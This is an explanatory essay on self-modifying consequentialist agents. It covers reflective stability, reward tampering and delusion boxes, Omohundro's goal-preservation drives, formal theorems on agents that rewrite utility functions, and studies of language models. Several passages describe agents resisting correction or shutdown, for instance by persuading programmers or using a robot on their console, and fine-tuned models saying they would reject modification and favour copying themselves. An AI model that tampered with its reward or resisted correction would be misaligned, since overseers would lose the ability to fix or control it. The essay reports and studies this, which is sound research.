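# Does consequentialist agency survive self-modification, and must it end in wireheading?

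## What do the terms mean, and what exactly is claimed?

A consequentialist agent selects its actions, plans or policies by their predicted results. Many formal models of intelligent machines describe such an agent. These models are harder to reason about when the agent can act on itself as well as on the world. An agent that can rewrite its own goals, sensors and beliefs may produce later versions that no longer reason as it did. It may also find that the easiest way to get a high score is to change how the score is computed, which researchers call wireheading. One response to both worries is a standing policy that bars the agent from pursuing certain consequences, or from counting them at all when it chooses. The claim at issue is that nothing short of such a policy will solve these problems.

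### Consequentialism as a way of choosing

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that the right thing, in any domain, is whatever has the best consequences (Vinding, 2023, *A Gödelesque argument against being a pure consequentialist*). A consequentialist agent need not hold this view. The term describes how the agent makes decisions, and "best" means best by the agent's own preferences, which may be petty or vicious. For example, a burglar who picks the house where he expects the most silver and the fewest neighbours is a consequentialist agent.

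Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains what the procedure requires through the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. Anyone who predicts that this machine would improve its own intelligence assumes that it can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, that it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself, that it ranks the two futures accordingly, and that it acts on the ranking. A chess program that searches many moves ahead also forecasts outcomes, ranks them and acts on the ranking, but only within the game.

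Some systems, which Arbital calls pseudoconsequentialist, only resemble consequentialists. A program that has learned the video game Pong may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle; it may just repeat moves that won in the past. Natural selection forecasts nothing when it produces spiders that build webs. Its difference from a consequentialist shows when the environment changes, as when humans began to use birth control. The worries about self-modification apply most directly to agents that forecast, because only they can foresee the effects of changing themselves.

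Forecasts are seldom certain, and an uncertain agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes. It needs a utility function: a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, higher for those the agent prefers. It then chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $a$ is an available action, $o$ is an outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes the action, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. The agent multiplies probability by utility for each outcome, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total.

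Suppose a traveller can take a cheap bus, with an 80% chance of catching her flight, or an expensive taxi that is certain to get her there in time. She likes "caught the flight cheaply" best, "caught it at a high fare" next and "missed it" least. That ranking alone does not determine her choice. If the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0, the bus has an expected utility of 8 and the taxi 9, so she takes the taxi. If the middle utility is 5 instead, her ranking is the same but she takes the bus.

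### Tiling and reflective stability

Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own goals, beliefs, sensors or decision procedure. Building a successor also counts.

An agent is reflectively stable with respect to a feature if it could change that feature but prefers to keep it. A property tiles when an agent that has it would, given the choice, choose for its later selves and successors to have it too. Suppose a baker who weighs her flour has to train a replacement. If she would only train someone who also weighs flour, she is reflectively stable in that respect. If her replacement would in turn train a baker who weighs flour, and so on, the habit tiles.

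Reflective stability requires more than an agent's willingness to build others of its kind. *Reflective stability*, a glossary entry on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is good enough. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser, since it expects the maximiser's results to be good enough. The entry calls this agent reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

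Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, make the idea more exact by dividing an agent into moments, one for each decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties tiles when earlier moments trust later ones. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent might trust its later self when it can change only that self's memory, but not when it can also edit that self's goals. Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property will not generally tile on its own, because whatever else the argument for its survival relies on has to survive too.

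Safety features show why the question matters in practice. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on the problem, says that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it.

### Four things called wireheading

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that electric current delivered to certain regions of a rat's brain could act as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), the discovery began when Olds noticed that a rat in an open field kept returning to the spot where it had last received a quarter-second burst of current, triggered by a hand-held button. Tests followed in a Skinner box, where the animal could stimulate itself by pressing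 a bar. Rats in such experiments neglected food and sleep to press the bar.

Wireheading means raising the measure by which an agent judges success without bringing about what the measure stands for. This covers several different acts, and people often conflate them when arguing about wireheading. A toy world makes them easier to separate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent on a grid that can push rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, so at each step the agent receives a reward equal to the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

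An agent that seizes its reward channel is the closest match to the rat. The reward channel is the physical and computational route by which the reward number reaches the agent, and whoever controls the route can send any number down it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents (agents that act to collect as much reward as possible), includes a grid with one special tile. Stepping on it lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest feasible number, about 10<sup>16</sup>. In the diamond world, an agent that did this would receive 10<sup>16</sup> while the count was still two or three.

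An agent that feeds itself false observations corrupts the input to its reward machinery but leaves the machinery alone. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. In their diamond world, the agent can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It collects the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The general version of this in formal models is the delusion box, which lets an agent choose its own observations. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that theorists find the delusion box useful because any agent with sensors can deceive its own sensors, whereas many agents have no reward signal and so have nothing that corresponds exactly to the rat's wire.

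A third possibility is that the agent rewrites its utility function, the rule that says what counts as good. It can do this without anyone touching a sensor or wire. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives the extreme case, a new utility function that assigns 1, the highest possible value, to every future. The diamond agent would then score as well by standing still as by working. Everitt and colleagues class both this rewriting and the seizure of the reward channel as tampering with the reward function, because both interfere with the program that computes the reward or with its output. The two are still worth distinguishing, since an agent can have a utility function without a reward channel.

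Last, an agent may adopt beliefs because they are pleasant or useful, not because the evidence supports them. Its sensors work and its goals are unchanged, but it concludes that the diamonds are already home because it wants to believe it. People do the same when they leave a bill unopened and assume it is small. Useful beliefs fit the general definition less neatly, because they can bring about some of what the agent wants. An athlete who convinces herself that she will win may run faster as a result.

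Writers disagree about what counts as wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats the delusion box as, in a sense, a formal version of it, while Everitt and colleagues mention the word in connection with tampering with the reward function and discuss false observations separately. Most writers do distinguish wireheading from exploiting a badly written goal. If the diamond-counting program gave credit for fragments, and the agent smashed one diamond into ten pieces, the program would be working exactly as written and the fault would be the programmer's. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) use "reward hacking" for the broad class that includes such cases, and reserve "wireheading" for interference with the measurement itself. They make this distinction because fixing a badly written goal means writing a better one, while preventing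 wireheading means designing the agent so that it does not control its own reward signal and cannot come to control it.

### Two readings of a forbidden consequence

The term "forbidden-consequences policy" covers two quite different standing rules. An agent may be forbidden to pursue certain results, or forbidden to count them as reasons, however good it calculates them to be.

On one reading, the agent is not allowed to pursue the result. A negotiator may know that bribing officials would win a contract he badly wants, and still rule out bribery. In the formula, a rule like this removes actions from the list before the agent compares them.

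On the other reading, the agent may not count the result as a reason. Similarly, a juror who foresees that an acquittal will be unpopular may vote either way, but must not let the unpopularity influence the decision. Such a rule leaves the agent's available actions unchanged but excludes some consequences from its evaluation of them. If an agent's camera is dirty, for example, cleaning the lens might raise its reward. A ban on altering its own sensors would prevent it from cleaning the lens, but a rule that reward gained by altering sensors counts for nothing would still let it clean the lens to see better.

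This second reading resembles the familiar rule that a claim's bad effects are no evidence that it is false. An argument that breaks this rule is an appeal to consequences. Jessica Taylor's *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019) objected to such appeals. *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) explains that the dialogue used the phrase more broadly than usual, to include arguments that something should not be said because saying it would have bad effects.

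### The argument

With these terms in place, the claim can take the form of four numbered steps.

1. A consequentialist agent treats every change to itself as one more action.
2. Some of those changes raise its measure of success more cheaply than changing the world does.
3. So it makes them, and what remains no longer pursues the original ends.
4. Only a rule that is not itself open to case-by-case weighing stops this.

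Under premise 1, "rewrite my utility function" is one of the actions an agent can choose, just as "push the diamond left" is. Demski and colleagues likewise treat self-modifying actions as a subset of the agent's actions in their mathematics, and give the example of a robot that takes a soldering iron to its own circuits. The premise is most far-reaching when the change is to a belief, because "believe that the diamonds are home" then counts as an action too. Asking whether an agent should choose its beliefs by their consequences is therefore a test of premise 1.

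Premise 2 concerns how much effort tampering takes and what the measure is. According to Everitt and colleagues, tampering is a means to reward only if the agent can bring it about and it increases the reward the agent observes. *AIXIjs* describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational thing to do for an agent that maximises reward and can step on the special tile. The premise is about which action scores best by the agent's own measure, and a trained system does not always end up taking that action. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, relieved their artificial "needs" and left their task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked. These agents wireheaded even though the calculation in premise 2 was not true of them. Testing the premise itself means asking which agents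 choose to wirehead, and whether a goal can be about the world rather than the agent's record of it. If it can, an improved record need not count as success.

Premise 3 contains an inference and a prediction. The inference is that an agent will make a change if it could score more highly afterwards. Whether this holds depends on which goals the agent uses to judge the result. Under current-goal evaluation, the agent judges every future by the goals it has now, including futures in which its goals have changed. We can therefore test premise 3 by asking whether a consequentialist keeps its goals when it can rewrite them. The standard example is Gandhi, who wants nobody killed, considering a pill that would make him want to kill.

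The original ends could also be lost without any wireheading. An agent might build a successor it has no good grounds to trust. Agents that act only on what they can prove face a known difficulty here, the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes it hard for such an agent to trust a successor that uses the same proof system. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this trust as a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. An agent might also deliberately adopt another way of deciding because it sees that this would serve its ends better. Assessing premise 3 therefore also requires asking whether a consequentialist can trust a successor that reasons as well as it does, and when it would do better by becoming something other than a consequentialist.

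Premise 4 calls for a rule that the agent does not reconsider each time, because if the agent treats its prohibition as one more consideration with a large penalty attached, a large enough prize, such as 10<sup>16</sup>, outweighs the penalty. Whether anyone can meet this requirement depends on whether an agent can be built to leave some consequences out of account. To test the word "stops", we have to ask whether the prohibition would last, since an agent able to rewrite its goals may be able to rewrite its rules, and what drawbacks each option has. The word "only" makes a separate claim, which is false if wireheading can be avoided some other way, even if a prohibition would work.

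## Does a consequentialist keep its goals when it can rewrite them?

Premise 3 of the argument is that an agent will change itself whenever it could score higher afterwards. The usual reply is the story of Gandhi and the pill. In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, Gandhi knows that the pill would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he expects that he would then murder people, and he counts those deaths as bad. He might be very pleased with the murders after taking the pill, but he makes the choice using the preferences he has beforehand.

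A paperclip maximiser would reason in the same way. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines such a machine considering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. With no neutral standard of "better", the machine can only compare how many paperclips would result from keeping its goal and from switching, and keeping it nearly always leads to more. If all consequentialists use current-goal evaluation like this, the inference in premise 3 is wrong, because a high score by a new standard gives them no reason to adopt that standard.

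### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) extended this thought to machines, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives". By this he meant tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these drives leads almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification.

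His reasoning is that the effects of self-modification last. A program that makes its algorithms more efficient does better from then on, but one that slightly alters its goals may do worse, by its present standards, for just as long. A program therefore has reason to study its own workings and make its goals explicit before it changes anything. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. It would fail at its old goal and also work against it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds a chess robot that resists any attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

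These examples use goals picked to make the point. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose basic desires are selected at random, and found that instrumental rationality still favours choices that preserve those desires. Gallow calls this a bias, a more cautious claim than Omohundro's "almost all".

Omohundro listed three exceptions himself. All three arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world:

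- An agent's goal might be about the stored function. If it wants the function inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, the best thing it can do is overwrite that function.
- Storage might be so expensive that the agent gains by deleting parts of the function it never expects to use.
- An agent in a conflict might give itself a taste for revenge, even revenge that costs it dearly, and show opponents its new preferences so that they leave it alone. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

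*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a more cooperative version of the third case, in which an agent makes itself always want to honour contracts so that others will deal with it more readily. Omohundro later added cases of hardship, in which a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, or a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. All these cases are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals, but they follow from current-goal evaluation because the agent still judges the change by the goals it has beforehand.

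According to Arbital, a consequentialist agent will want stable preferences if it understands how its code relates to events in the world, but it also needs skill at self-modification to have them. A less advanced agent may be unable to tell which rewrites lead to which outcomes, in which case it must either leave itself unchanged or gamble on a rewrite. Similarly, if a stranger offers Gandhi an unlabelled pill and says it improves memory, Gandhi's horror of murder does not help him decide whether to swallow it, because he cannot tell what the pill would do.

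### A formal version

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter worked out what the argument requires in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step $t$, their agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which is what the agent observes. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks the next action given the history.

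In most models an action affects only the world. Here each action has two parts, and there are two versions of the model:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t = (\check a_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

In both models, $\check a_t$ is the part of the action that affects the world, such as moving a knight. In the policy-modification model, the second part is the policy that will choose the agent's next action. In the utility-modification model, it is the utility function the agent will have at the next step, and the agent's later self then does whatever is best by that function. An agent that wants to stay as it is chooses its current policy or utility function again. Both models essentially assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, which is a deliberate exaggeration of its powers.

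Everitt, Filan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three ways the agent could value its actions, which determine whether it uses the bug.

The value $Q$ of an action is the utility the agent expects at that step plus the value $V$ of everything after it. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With $h_{<k}$ for the history before step $k$ and $h_{1:k}$ for the history up to and including it, the three value functions are

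$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{<k}a_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{1:k})\big]$$

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{<k}a_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h_{1:k})+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{1:k})\big]$$

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_{<k}a_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h_{1:k})+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_{1:k})\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the percepts the agent might receive, weighted by its beliefs about them. The letter $t$ marks the moment at which the agent is deciding, and $k$ is the step it is thinking about.

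The first formula describes a hedonistic agent, which scores step $k$ with $u_{k+1}$, the function it will have by the end of that step. The second describes an ignorant agent, which scores every step with its current function, $u_t$, but assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. The third describes a realistic agent, which also scores every step with $u_t$ but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have by then, as the superscript $\pi_{k+1}$ indicates.

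### An example by hand

Suppose a machine's utility function $u_1$ counts paperclips. The machine decides once whether to rewrite this function, and then its later self acts. Only the final result counts, so we can ignore discounting. If the machine keeps $u_1$, its later self makes 100 paperclips. If it switches to $u_2$, which gives 1,000 to every possible history, its later self has no reason to do anything and makes none. (The formal model uses utilities between 0 and 1. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 would fit them into that range without changing any choice.)

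The hedonistic agent scores the result with whichever function it will have at the end. Keeping $u_1$ gives 100 and switching gives 1,000, so it switches.

The ignorant agent expects to go on making paperclips whether it keeps $u_1$ or switches. It predicts 100 paperclips in both cases and scores both futures with $u_1$, so the two options tie. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it will make 50 paperclips on average instead of the 100 it predicts.

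The realistic agent foresees that its later self would sit idle if it switched utility functions. Using $u_1$, it scores switching at 0 and keeping its current function at 100, so it doesn't switch.

| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | What it does | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either | 100 or 0 |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps | 100 |

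The hedonistic agent would switch even if it predicted perfectly that it would then make no paperclips, because it would still expect a score of 1,000. The ignorant agent judges outcomes by the right standard but predicts them wrongly. The realistic agent has no special attachment to $u_1$ and would adopt another function if that would lead its later self to make 101 paperclips.

### Why the proofs work

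The theorem about hedonistic agents follows from simple arithmetic. Utilities cannot exceed 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that installs the constant utility function 1 at every step gets this total, so its policy is optimal. This is true whatever else the agent does, so it can lose every game of chess and still get the maximum value. The theorem assumes that the constant function is available, and it still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its later selves will act. In the worst scenario that Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider, the agent comes to care only about surviving to enjoy its score.

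The theorem for ignorant agents is that two plans have equal value if they differ only in a self-modification. It assumes modification-independence, which means that the agent's beliefs about percepts, its utility functions and the policies it can choose do not depend on which modifications it has made. The agent therefore predicts the same percepts and later actions under both plans and scores them with the same utility function, so the expected utilities it adds up are the same for each plan. An ignorant agent may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

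The main theorem covers realistic agents whose beliefs and first utility function $u_1$ are modification-independent, and whose first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic formula. It shows that at every later step, whatever has happened, the agent's current policy chooses an action exactly as good by $u_1$ as the one $\pi_1$ would have chosen.

The proof goes step by step. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to step $t$ and is considering a successor that would do worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. It could instead take the same action in the world and hand control to $\pi_1$. Each percept has the same probability either way, because the choice of successor cannot affect which percept arrives. The successor does no better than $\pi_1$ after any percept and strictly worse after at least one. The model requires the agent to give every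 percept a probability above zero, so the successor's expected value is strictly lower, and an agent choosing optimally will not pick it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each one after that.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by $u_1$, since the formula adds up expected $u_1$-utility. The theorem's contribution is that every optimal policy is safe, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That guarantee is weak because it also holds for ignorant agents, which may rewrite themselves at any time since they see no difference between doing so and not.

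Under the theorem, a realistic agent may still replace its code with faster code that behaves in essentially the same way. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might behave badly in situations that never arise.

### What the theorem leaves out

The agent in these models knows what each modification will do. Arbital's less advanced agents lack this ability, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The assumption is strong when the modification is a new reasoner, because the agent must have grounds to trust the reasoner's future conclusions, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

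Modification-independence also rules out each of Omohundro's three exceptions. An agent that wants its stored utility function to be zero has a utility function that depends on its own modifications. If deleting part of the function frees up useful memory, if rivals back off when they see a taste for revenge, or if a marketer pays the agent to change its goals, then what the agent observes depends on what it has done to itself. So the theorem describes an agent whose inner workings nobody else can see or respond to. When others can respond, a realistic agent may best serve $u_1$ by giving it up.

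The theorem also does not rule out an agent corrupting its percepts. The realistic chess player will not replace its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard program to give rewards for games it has not won, or use a delusion box.

The original goal may not deserve protection. If designers specify $u_1$ wrongly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intend the agent to start with a rough goal and improve that goal by learning, it may turn itself into an agent that does not learn, because learning would move it away from its present goal. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* gives a similar example, in which a paperclip maximiser whose code contains a shutdown procedure does not want the procedure to run. If it cannot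 edit its own code, it might have a robot operate the programmers' console, or persuade the programmers to make the edit.

It may be possible to write goals that do not give an agent a reason to preserve them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that almost any goal does give such a reason, and proposes a way to convert a goal into one that lets the agent accept updates. Roughly, the new goal is to take the actions that would be good under the old goal, while accepting updates sent through designated channels. The agent would still judge everything by its current goals, but those goals would no longer give it a reason to resist correction.

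### Is current-goal evaluation part of consequentialism?

The theorem depends on the agent foreseeing the effects of its modifications and judging them by its present goals. If being a consequentialist by definition includes meeting both conditions, premise 3 fails for all consequentialists; otherwise, it fails only for agents that meet them.

A consequentialist chooses actions by their predicted results, and one result of rewriting its goals is a changed later self. An agent that doesn't foresee this change is still a consequentialist, but it has a false picture of the world, like someone who plans an early start tomorrow on the assumption that tonight's drinking will have no effect.

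It is less clear whether a consequentialist must judge by its present goals. The expected-utility formula in the first section contains a single utility function $U$, which could be the agent's function now or later. This makes no difference while the agent's goals are fixed, but once it can rewrite them, we have to choose between the two.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compared three agents whose utility functions can change. The first acts on its present function as though that function will never change. The second maximises the value its function gives at each moment, taking future changes to the function into account. The third judges everything by the function it will have at the end. Heinisch tested them on Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximal utility from then on in return for becoming a simpleton that takes the same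 action forever.

The first agent plans for opportunities that it will predictably fail to take. The second accepts the Gambit if the later gains outweigh the immediate loss, and the third always accepts it. Heinisch settled on the second agent, which is essentially the hedonistic one, and invited readers to find its flaws. A commenter then proposed a fourth agent, which judges the future by its present function while knowing that a different function will make the later choices. This is the realistic agent, and it refuses the Gambit.

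A small game from the same discussion shows how such an agent behaves when it cannot prevent a change to its goals. The agent chooses A or B twice. Under its present utility function, the sequence AA is worth 10, AB is worth −1, BA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. Between the two choices, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignores the swap picks A, expecting 10, but its later self then picks B, and the result is worth −1 by the original function. An agent that foresees the swap has to treat its later self almost as another player. It knows that its later self will pick B after either first choice, so it picks B first and gets 1.

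A recent paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* by Southan, Ward and Semler, makes a stronger objection: rationality does not require agents to keep their goals at all. The paper distinguishes choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves. An agent fails at the first if it has a goal and does not take a means that the goal requires. An agent that abandons the goal no longer has it, so it cannot fail in this way. For example, a woman who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train is inconsistent until she stops wanting to run it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* likewise lists dropping the end as one of three ways to escape this inconsistency, on one common reading of the requirement to take necessary means.

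The objection seems right about goals that simply lapse. It is less convincing about an agent that has to decide whether to change its goal. The paperclip machine makes that decision while it still wants paperclips, and what it wants is paperclips over the whole future. Rewriting its function is an action like any other, and it scores 0 against 100. A commenter quoted on LessWrong's page about the paper writes preferences of this kind as

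$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $V_{t_0}$ is what the agent values at the present time $t_0$. The commenter thinks people are likely to build AIs like this, partly because humans are roughly like this, and partly because nobody has a good plan for very useful AIs that are not. That is a prediction about design. Southan, Ward and Semler could accept it and still deny that rationality requires such preferences.

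Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "its goals". The hedonistic agent can also be described as having one fixed goal, which is to get high readings from whatever utility function it holds at the time. Rewriting the function is a good way to achieve that goal. But this agent would refuse a pill that made it care about paperclips and ignore the readings, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses his. So any agent that chooses by a fixed standard, and foresees the effects of changing it, has a reason to keep that standard. In this sense, current-goal evaluation is part of consequentialism.

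The standard the agent uses need not be the utility function its designers wrote down. That depends on how they built the agent, which gives premise 3 some support. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that an agent built to optimise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, will have an incentive to modify itself. Yampolskiy concluded in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving machines was still unsolved, although many people thought otherwise.

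### Evidence from language models

A language model has no explicit utility function, so it is not obvious that the theorems apply to one. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model's goal might become less stable as the model gets better at replanning. Someone working on a long task has a stack of plans, with the overall goal at the top and the current step at the bottom. When a step fails, a good planner goes back up the stack and tries something else. A model that became very good at this might one day go back as far as its goal, reconsider it and drop it. The paper tested for early signs of this in models that are now old.

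The researchers ran three experiments. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations that do not factor, with instructions to try factoring first and use the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers interrupted the models at intervals and asked whether it was time to switch methods. GPT-4 became much more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In another experiment, four models chose repeatedly among three slot machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. None reliably settled on the best machine, and the researchers saw no obvious trend with scale.

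The third experiment looked for circular preferences. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. Lucassen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have in the card game Dominion. They asked about every pair in a random set of six cards, using 50 such sets for each of six prompt wordings. When they found a cycle, they asked the model whether to remove it. GPT-4 had consistently fewer cycles and always chose to remove them, under all six wordings. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. Ignorance of the game probably does not explain the cycles, because both models did well on four pairs in which one card is strictly better. In 100 trials of each pair, GPT-4 always chose the better card, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so in all but 11 trials, all on the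 same pair.

Lucassen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that preference instability increases with capability. That interpretation is strained for the card experiment, because the stronger model had more consistent preferences. They mean that the stronger model was also more likely to abandon an inconsistent preference once it recognized the inconsistency, and they acknowledge that the smaller number of cycles is hard to interpret. Preferences among Dominion cards are also preferences about how to win, so a realistic agent would make them consistent too, because it was keeping its goal.

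In more recent work, models edit something closer to themselves. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt and could draft a new one, test it in conversations, adopt it, and repeat until it declared itself finished. In some of the 54 runs (nine per model), the model had no assigned goal. In others, it was told to make itself happier, or to make itself better in whatever sense it chose.

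Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked their revisions as finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs. One GPT-4o run, which Stroganov extended by hand, reached 101 rounds of revision. The prompts of all six models contained similar stated values, such as honesty, clarity and curiosity, which persisted through more than 100 revisions even as the wording changed.

This is weak evidence of goal preservation, because Stroganov measured the content of the prompts and not how the models behaved. The models also could not change their weights, the numbers set by training, so any values they had learned in training were still there each time they wrote a new prompt.

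*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits Omohundro's account less well. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of what they are, then asked them to choose among hypothetical options about modification, replacement, copying and the design of their successors. Some of the fine-tuned models rejected modifications to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than the originals did. This could happen even when the description contained no goals or preferences. Omohundro argues that an agent resists modification to protect its goals, but here changing a model's self-description was enough to make it say that it would resist. The models only answered single questions, without tools or access to their own weights, and the researchers did not test whether the models would act on their stated preferences.

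## Which agents choose to wirehead?

The realistic agent from the last section leaves its utility function alone, but it may still fake its observations. Whether it has a reason to depends on what its utility function rewards. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this question for four kinds of agent. They first gave each agent complete control over its own observations, then also let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Three of the four end up deceiving themselves.

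Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. Their conclusions are therefore less secure than the theorems about hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents.

### Four agents with one design

All four agents are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and plans accordingly. No real computer could run such an agent, but it is useful in theory because it plans perfectly for whatever goal it has, so any odd behaviour must come from the goal.

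The agent assigns a value to each history $h$ and to each action $a$ it might take next:

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha)$$

Here $\rho(o\mid ha)$ is the probability the agent gives to observation $o$ if it takes action $a$ after history $h$. The first line averages over the observations that might follow an action. The second adds the utility $u$ of the history so far to the value of the best next action. The weight $w$ says how much a step counts, given how far it lies in the future. The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$:

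| Agent | What earns utility | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its latest observation | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set condition, once only | Every step, each worth half the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | Guessing its next observation correctly | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Only the step $m$ steps away |

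### What each agent does with a delusion box

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. It turns each observation $o^e_t$ from the world into the observation $o_t$ that the agent receives. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The world has no access to the box's program. The agent is not told that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident of the box's existence as their arguments require.

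The reinforcement learner can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let $P$ be its confidence that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards in any world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

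$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent averages a reward of 0.5 without the box, it switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box works. If it averages 0.9, it may not switch until it is about 91% sure. A higher average reward $\bar r$ delays the switch but cannot prevent it, because the threshold is below 1 whenever $\bar r$ is. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes, in restating the argument, that exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary.

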